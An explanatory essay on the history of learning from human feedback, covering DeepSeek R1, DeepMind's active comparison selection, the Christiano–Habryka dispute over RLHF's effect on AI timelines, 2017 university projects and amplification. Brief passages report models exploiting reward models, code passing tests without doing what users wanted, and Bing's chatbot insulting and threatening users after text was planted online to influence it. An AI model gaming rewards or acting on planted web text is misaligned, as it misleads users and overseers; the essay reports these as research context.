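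For mathematics and programming, developers can often check a model's answers with a program instead of a human or a learned reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, largely on problems where a program could compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against tests. It avoided learned reward models for these problems because the model being trained can exploit them. For general requests, which no program can check, DeepSeek still used a reward model, as in the 2017 method, but trained it on comparisons made by another of its language models, with hardly any from humans.

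Training on checked answers again uses a reward that a programmer can write down, much like the Atari score. This brings back the old difficulty, because code can pass every test and still not do what the user wanted.

People are still part of the process, though. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, lists human feedback among the techniques used to make the models helpful, honest and harmless, along with constitutional AI and training for particular character traits. It does not report how much each technique contributed. Human comparisons are most useful for judging what people like, such as a response's tone or level of detail. Automatic judges often depend on them too, because a model that predicts preferences usually had to learn them from people.

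### Getting more from each comparison

Human feedback is still expensive, so laboratories look for ways to use less of it. Christiano's idea of asking people about the most informative cases had given mixed results in 2017. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026) reported much larger gains at Google DeepMind from a refined version of the same idea.

The researchers used a version of Google's Gemma with nine billion parameters. For each request, the model writes 16 answers. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which answer in a pair a person would choose, and the program selects the pair on which their predictions vary most for a person to judge. One test request was to say whether a remark about getting water from vegetables was positive or negative. The program paired "positive" with "Neutral", because a choice between "Positive."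 and "Positive sentiment." would have given it almost no new information.

The reward model and the policy both update after every 64 choices. Earlier systems that updated this often tended to improve for a while and then get sharply worse. Asghari and colleagues kept the policy improving by adding a small positive number to the training signal for each answer. Without the addition, if the reward model gives one answer a 0.8 chance of beating another, the signal is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 for the better answer and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for the worse one, so training pushes one up as hard as it pushes the other down. Adding 0.05, for example, changes the signals to +0.35 and −0.25.

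With fewer than 20,000 choices, this system matched one that had learned from 200,000. The second system was easy to beat because it collected all its choices on answers from the starting model, as in the Pong runs that had gone wrong in 2017. A version that collected new choices every 25,600 comparisons did better, but not as well as the new method.

The choices also came from a reward model instead of people. The model was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and had learned from real human feedback. It judged the final results too, so a policy that had picked up its quirks would have counted as an improvement. The 2017 team had used real people partly to avoid such doubts.

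Asghari and colleagues also predicted a thousandfold gain, with a million choices achieving what would otherwise take a billion. They based this figure on two fitted curves, one of which they extended to 5,000 times the amount of data in the experiment, so the tenfold gain is more reliable. Their method doesn't help when answers are too complicated for a person to compare. For those cases, they suggested having an AI system explain why one answer is better and asking a person to check the explanation. One example they gave was debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed in 2018.

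## Whether it would have happened without the laboratories or the grants

ChatGPT made RLHF famous, and in early 2023 people in AI safety argued about whether Christiano should have worked on it. He wrote in his retrospective that others would have developed the method anyway. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF had made ChatGPT a success and thereby drawn a lot of money into AI.

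### The disagreement between Christiano and Habryka

Habryka complained that people who defended RLHF told him both that somebody else would have done the work anyway and that it was important that they themselves did it, which he found hard to reconcile. Christiano replied that he had never doubted RLHF would come, but had wanted it to come early so that researchers could see how it failed and move on to harder problems. Both claims can be true if the work made RLHF arrive earlier, but then the benefit and the harm both depend on how much earlier it came.

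| Question | Christiano's view | Habryka's view |
|---|---|---|
| Would others have adopted RLHF? | Yes, sooner or later | Less certain, because no independent laboratory had done so |
| When? | Once it mattered commercially | Perhaps not soon, judging by how long other laboratories had gone without it |
| How much did it contribute to ChatGPT's success? | Not much; training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect | Most of it |
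| How much sooner will powerful AI arrive because of ChatGPT? | One to four weeks | Eight to sixteen weeks |

These questions need different evidence. If another company adopted RLHF in 2023, that would show the method could spread, but it would be weak evidence about whether ChatGPT needed it.

### Whether another team would have done it

Christiano thought John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, was the group most likely to have adopted RLHF anyway. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would have used RLHF or "something else equally good" without any prompting from the safety team.

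Habryka did not find this convincing. Schulman cared about safety too, and Habryka thought Schulman might not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so he is not a good example of someone who would have reached the idea without Christiano.

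Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano had not influenced. He set Anthropic aside because so many of its staff came from OpenAI, and said no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own system. He overlooked DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow, but Irving had come to DeepMind from OpenAI, so DeepMind was not an independent case either.

Google's LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot 3 did not use RLHF in 2022, which supports Habryka's view on timing. Habryka also remembered Christiano arguing, before ChatGPT came out, that if a lack of RLHF were holding back commercial products, more people who wanted to build such products would already be working on it. Habryka admitted that he might have misremembered the details, but the two models count against that argument because they show that large companies can leave a useful published method unused for years.

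Meta's use of human feedback in Llama 2 supports Christiano's view that the method would eventually have been adopted anyway, though Meta would probably have taken longer without ChatGPT's example. In 2019, Böhm's group trained a summariser on human ratings without OpenAI's staff or its larger models, although it had access to the 2017 paper. It is therefore plausible that the method would have arrived a year or more later, but hard to believe that nobody would ever have tried it.

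The answer also depends on what counts as RLHF. Christiano thought that if people had not adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder alternatives worked just as well. OpenAI sold models trained to imitate highly rated answers, a method called FeedME, before it sold any listed as trained with reinforcement learning. Some form of training on human judgments was almost certain to reach customers, but it was less certain that it would combine comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning.

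### How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF

Habryka wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. This was an exaggeration, since ChatGPT started from the stronger GPT-3.5. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and had made it much easier to try than a service for programmers. People had also not noticed how good language models had become, and he expected them to find out by the time GPT-4 was released, if not before.

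Christiano compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was trained with FeedME, with its text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning. In the comparisons he had seen, reinforcement learning brought a real but modest improvement. Schulman later estimated that an outsider could have made something close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, which also supports Christiano's view.

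Another participant suggested that RLHF and imitation produce similarly good answers, but that RLHF does more to prevent bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about the worst answers than the typical ones, so average quality may be the wrong thing to compare. Habryka made the related argument that controlling what a chatbot says in detail would be much harder by writing examples for it to imitate than by using RLHF.

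Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot proved the point. Microsoft released it in February 2023, and it soon insulted and threatened some of its users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations, without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the choice between the two methods determined whether a company could sell the product.

Others in the discussion had different explanations. One noted that Bing's chatbot often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of LaMDA did not, even though neither had been trained with RLHF. This suggested that Microsoft had simply trained Bing's chatbot badly. Branwen pointed out that the chatbot also read web pages, and that some users had deliberately put text online to influence it. Ordinary tests would not have revealed this weakness. Habryka offered to bet that even after more training on examples,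 Bing would still have far worse failures than ChatGPT.

Bing is weak evidence for either side, because the people discussing it were guessing how Microsoft had trained it. A fair test would train the same model both ways, with equally good data, and release both versions to the public. OpenAI never published such a comparison. In the InstructGPT experiment, the model trained with RLHF had also learned from more human judgments.

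### From one product to the pace of AI

Habryka and Christiano differed on how much ChatGPT sped up AI, and their estimates were mostly guesses. Habryka thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year.

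Habryka multiplied the effect by three to five because he expected the extra money to go more directly towards building such AI than most AI investment did. He also worried about a race between Microsoft and Google, two companies he considered less careful than the leading AI laboratories. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight of the eight to sixteen weeks he estimated.

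Another participant doubted even the total. If four large companies each invested $50 billion in a year, with average pay of $300,000 and two dollars of other spending for every dollar of pay, each would need about 55,000 people. Their entire workforces were only about 100,000 to 200,000 each, so this participant guessed that the major companies together would spend closer to $50 billion.

Christiano's own figure of a few days came from his guess that he had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. Over four years, 0.3 percent is about four days. This estimate covers AI progress as a whole. RLHF was one of many contributions to that progress, so it could have arrived a year or two early and still have brought powerful AI forward by only days.

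Christiano said that he and Habryka persistently disagreed about technology in general. He thought underlying conditions mostly determined what got built, while Habryka gave more weight to particular decisions and products. Comparing RLHF with similar projects would test these views better than refining the estimates would.

### University projects in 2017

In 2017, at least three other groups that included university researchers published work on learning from human judgments. Their recorded funding came mainly from US government agencies and large companies, not from AI safety grants.

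At Berkeley, where Christiano was finishing his doctorate, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues asked people which of two simulated driving trajectories they preferred (*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, 2017). They presented the work at a conference in July, a month after OpenAI and DeepMind published their experiment. In her dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), Sadigh contrasted asking someone to rate a manoeuvre's safety from 1 to 10 with asking which of two manoeuvres is safer. Christiano had made much the same argument for comparisons in his essays.

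The mathematics was similar too. In a follow-up paper, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, gave each trajectory a reward equal to a weighted sum of its features. If ψ is the difference in features between two trajectories, and w is the list of weights, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · ψ))

The 2017 reward model used the same formula, but with a neural network instead of a weighted sum. Suppose the first drive scores two points higher than the second on speed and one point lower on distance from other cars. If the weights are 0.4 for speed and 0.5 for distance, w · ψ is 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the person should choose the first drive about 57 percent of the time.

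Each choice also narrows down the weights. Choosing the faster drive makes it less likely that this person cares more than twice as much about distance as about speed. Sadigh's program designed each new pair of drives so that either answer would rule out as many candidate weights as possible. A comparison provides at most one bit of information, and almost none if the answer is already predictable.

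The person had to wait while the program designed each question. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore had the program prepare several questions at once and discard near-duplicates. This took more questions but less time overall. They noted that deep reinforcement learning could increase the number of questions needed, and they continued to use weighted sums and simulated robots.

Sadigh's team had public money. CPS-VO (2018), an archive of research on computer-controlled physical systems, tags its paper with the number of a National Science Foundation (NSF) award. The archive lists the award as running from 2016 to 2021, led by Sanjit Seshia, one of the paper's authors. According to TerraSwarm Research Center's *TerraSwarm PIs Sanjit Seshia and Richard Murray Receive NSF "Frontier" Award* (2016), the award was worth $4.6 million. This is 92 times Christiano's 2015 grant, but it supported a large team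 for five years and was for research on semi-autonomous systems in general.

Another project, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), extended TAMER, the method in which an agent learns to predict a trainer's approval. *Deep TAMER* replaced TAMER's simple model with a deep neural network that could learn from the pixels of an Atari game. Three of the four authors worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. The fourth, Peter Stone, had helped to invent TAMER, and his group's funders included the NSF, Intel, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin.

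Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play Bowling, giving it about a thousand pieces of feedback. Every agent learned to play at least as well as its trainer, and six played better. Ordinary deep RL had done poorly at this game even after days of training. The researchers had already trained part of the network to compress images of the game, so the network had less to learn from the person. The program also stored every piece of feedback and used it many times.

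Warnell's team wrote that the OpenAI and DeepMind method needed about 10 million steps of simulation during the interaction and "extremely powerful hardware", while theirs ran on a consumer laptop. That overstates the hardware needed, since one cheap rented machine was enough for an Atari run. But Warnell's team did show that learning from human feedback with a deep network did not require a large laboratory. They tested their method on only one Atari game, Bowling, partly because collecting human feedback was so difficult.

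This method depends on the trainer recognising good actions soon after they happen. It suits bowling, because the trainer can see the number of fallen pins within a few seconds of each throw. With a language model, though, one could treat a whole answer as a single action, generate many answers and choose the one with the highest predicted approval. GopherCite did almost exactly this when it chose the best of 64 answers. The university work was fairly close to something useful for language models, but the researchers were working on games and robots.

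The third project tested an assumption behind TAMER, that a person's feedback on an action does not depend on how the agent has been behaving. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without walking through certain squares. The researchers had secretly programmed the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds it did badly, fairly well or perfectly, depending on the group, and in the third it did fairly well for every group. Workers could respond to each step with anything from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

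| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average response to its first step in the third round |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Fairly good | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People rewarded a step when it was an improvement and punished the same step when it was not. MacGlashan's team built this into an algorithm called COACH, which treats feedback as a measure of how much better an action is than what the agent usually does. If three actions are worth 10, 6 and 2 points, the 6-point action is 4 points better than usual for an agent that always takes the worst one. Once the agent always takes the best one, the 6-point action is 4 points worse than usual, so the trainer should discourage it.

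The result supports Christiano's worry that people's scores drift as a system improves. MacGlashan and colleagues used the drift as information about the agent's progress, while Christiano avoided it by asking for comparisons. One of the authors used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. In the conference version, MacGlashan and colleagues credited NASA, the NSF and the US Department of Agriculture with supporting one of the laboratories involved.

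*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to Minecraft, with the agent learning from raw pixels, and compared it with Deep TAMER. Researchers developed COACH further in its own field, as they did Sadigh's method, but none of these follow-ups led to a language product.

The university projects suggest that learning from human judgments would have continued without Christiano, OpenAI or the safety funders. They give weaker support to the claim that RLHF would have reached chatbots at about the same time. Sadigh wanted safe interaction between people and semi-autonomous cars, Warnell wanted agents that learn quickly, and MacGlashan wanted ordinary people to be able to teach robots. More money for these aims would probably have produced better robots. Christiano, by contrast, had a reason to move to language early because of his plans for amplification,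 and his colleagues at OpenAI were building language models.

### Amplification and debate

Amplification and debate are useful comparisons because they had nearly the same backing as RLHF. OpenAI paid for the research, and Christiano and Amodei worked on both methods there, while Irving worked on debate.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested amplification on algorithmic problems in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). The system learns to solve hard problems by combining its answers to easier ones. Suppose each page of a book sends the reader to another page, and the system must find where the reader ends up after 1,024 moves. If it can already answer for 512 moves, it can do so once, then again starting from the page it reached. It is then trained to give the 1,024-move answer directly, which prepares it to find the answer for 2,048 moves the same way.

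Some game-playing programs learn in a similar way, by searching for better moves and then training to find those moves without a search, but they also learn from whether they win. Amplification has no such outside score, so it depends on each step combining the easier answers correctly. In the paper's experiments, the method could learn complex behaviour efficiently on these artificial problems, but this did not show whether it would work on questions that people find hard to judge.

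Three years later OpenAI tried a related approach on novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Labellers could judge each stage quickly by reading the model's earlier summaries instead of the book. The team used both demonstrations and comparisons, as in its earlier work on Reddit posts.

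The resulting summaries were sensible, but matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5 percent of the books. A separate model that read only the summaries did well on a standard test of questions about books and film scripts. Wu's co-authors included Ouyang, Lowe, Leike and Christiano, who also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. The two projects came from the same laboratory and used the same family of models, but RLHF on ordinary requests became a product within months, while the work on books remained research.

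Model capability probably explains the difference. RLHF already worked well on small models, as InstructGPT had shown. In his exchange with Habryka, Christiano said he had expected debate and methods that split up a task to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. His estimate was too low by a factor of roughly 100. Outsiders put Curie at roughly 6.7 billion parameters. If he meant parameters, these methods needed a model with about 670 billion, nearly four times as many as the largest GPT-3.

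Christiano had hoped to move quickly from RLHF to more ambitious methods, but most of these did not work well on GPT-3. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his early work, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on problems suited to smaller models. Starting early still gave them examples of how the method fails and practice in collecting feedback.

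Grants did not make up for weak models either. Open Philanthropy also funded Ought, a nonprofit that studied how people could solve hard problems by dividing them into parts, but amplification did not become a standard way of training models. Parts of the idea have since spread in a simpler form, as developers now routinely use AI systems to judge other systems' answers. But laboratory backing was not enough to make Christiano's larger plan work on his schedule.

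### What the grants and the laboratories can claim

Grants can pay for work before any company has a reason to. In 2015 a laboratory would have had trouble justifying a salary for someone to write about overseeing AI systems that did not yet exist. Christiano's $50,000 grant paid for some of that writing and for some of his work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that gave the subject some legitimacy. If the paper brought the 2017 experiment forward by even a few months, the grant was well worth the money.

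The argument from contacts is weaker, since many of the donors, reviewers and researchers in the grants programme already knew one another.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Holden Karnofsky later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it was "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He wanted people to judge the grant separately from the company, since much of the grant's purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions.

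Some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, thought the money mattered less than the endorsement it implied. One argued that people from the movement who went to work at OpenAI had sped up AI by six months to three years, and that the $30 million grant itself had done very little. This person did not think the grant had brought most of them there.

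The laboratories deserve more credit for turning the idea into a product. They put experienced RL researchers on the 2017 experiment, and OpenAI later supplied language models, engineers and customers. OpenAI also continued the work after unpromising early results on text. A grantee on a one-year project might have had to report a disappointing result and look for more money.

Google and Meta had similar resources but did not make the same choice as OpenAI. OpenAI had a few people who wanted to use human feedback on language for their own reasons, and managers who let them. A funder can't get that combination just by giving money to a large AI company.

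Judging either form of support by RLHF alone would also be a mistake. People study Christiano's grant because RLHF became famous, and the other 36 projects in the same round get much less attention. Even Christiano, who knew RLHF and amplification better than almost anyone, wrongly expected amplification to follow soon.
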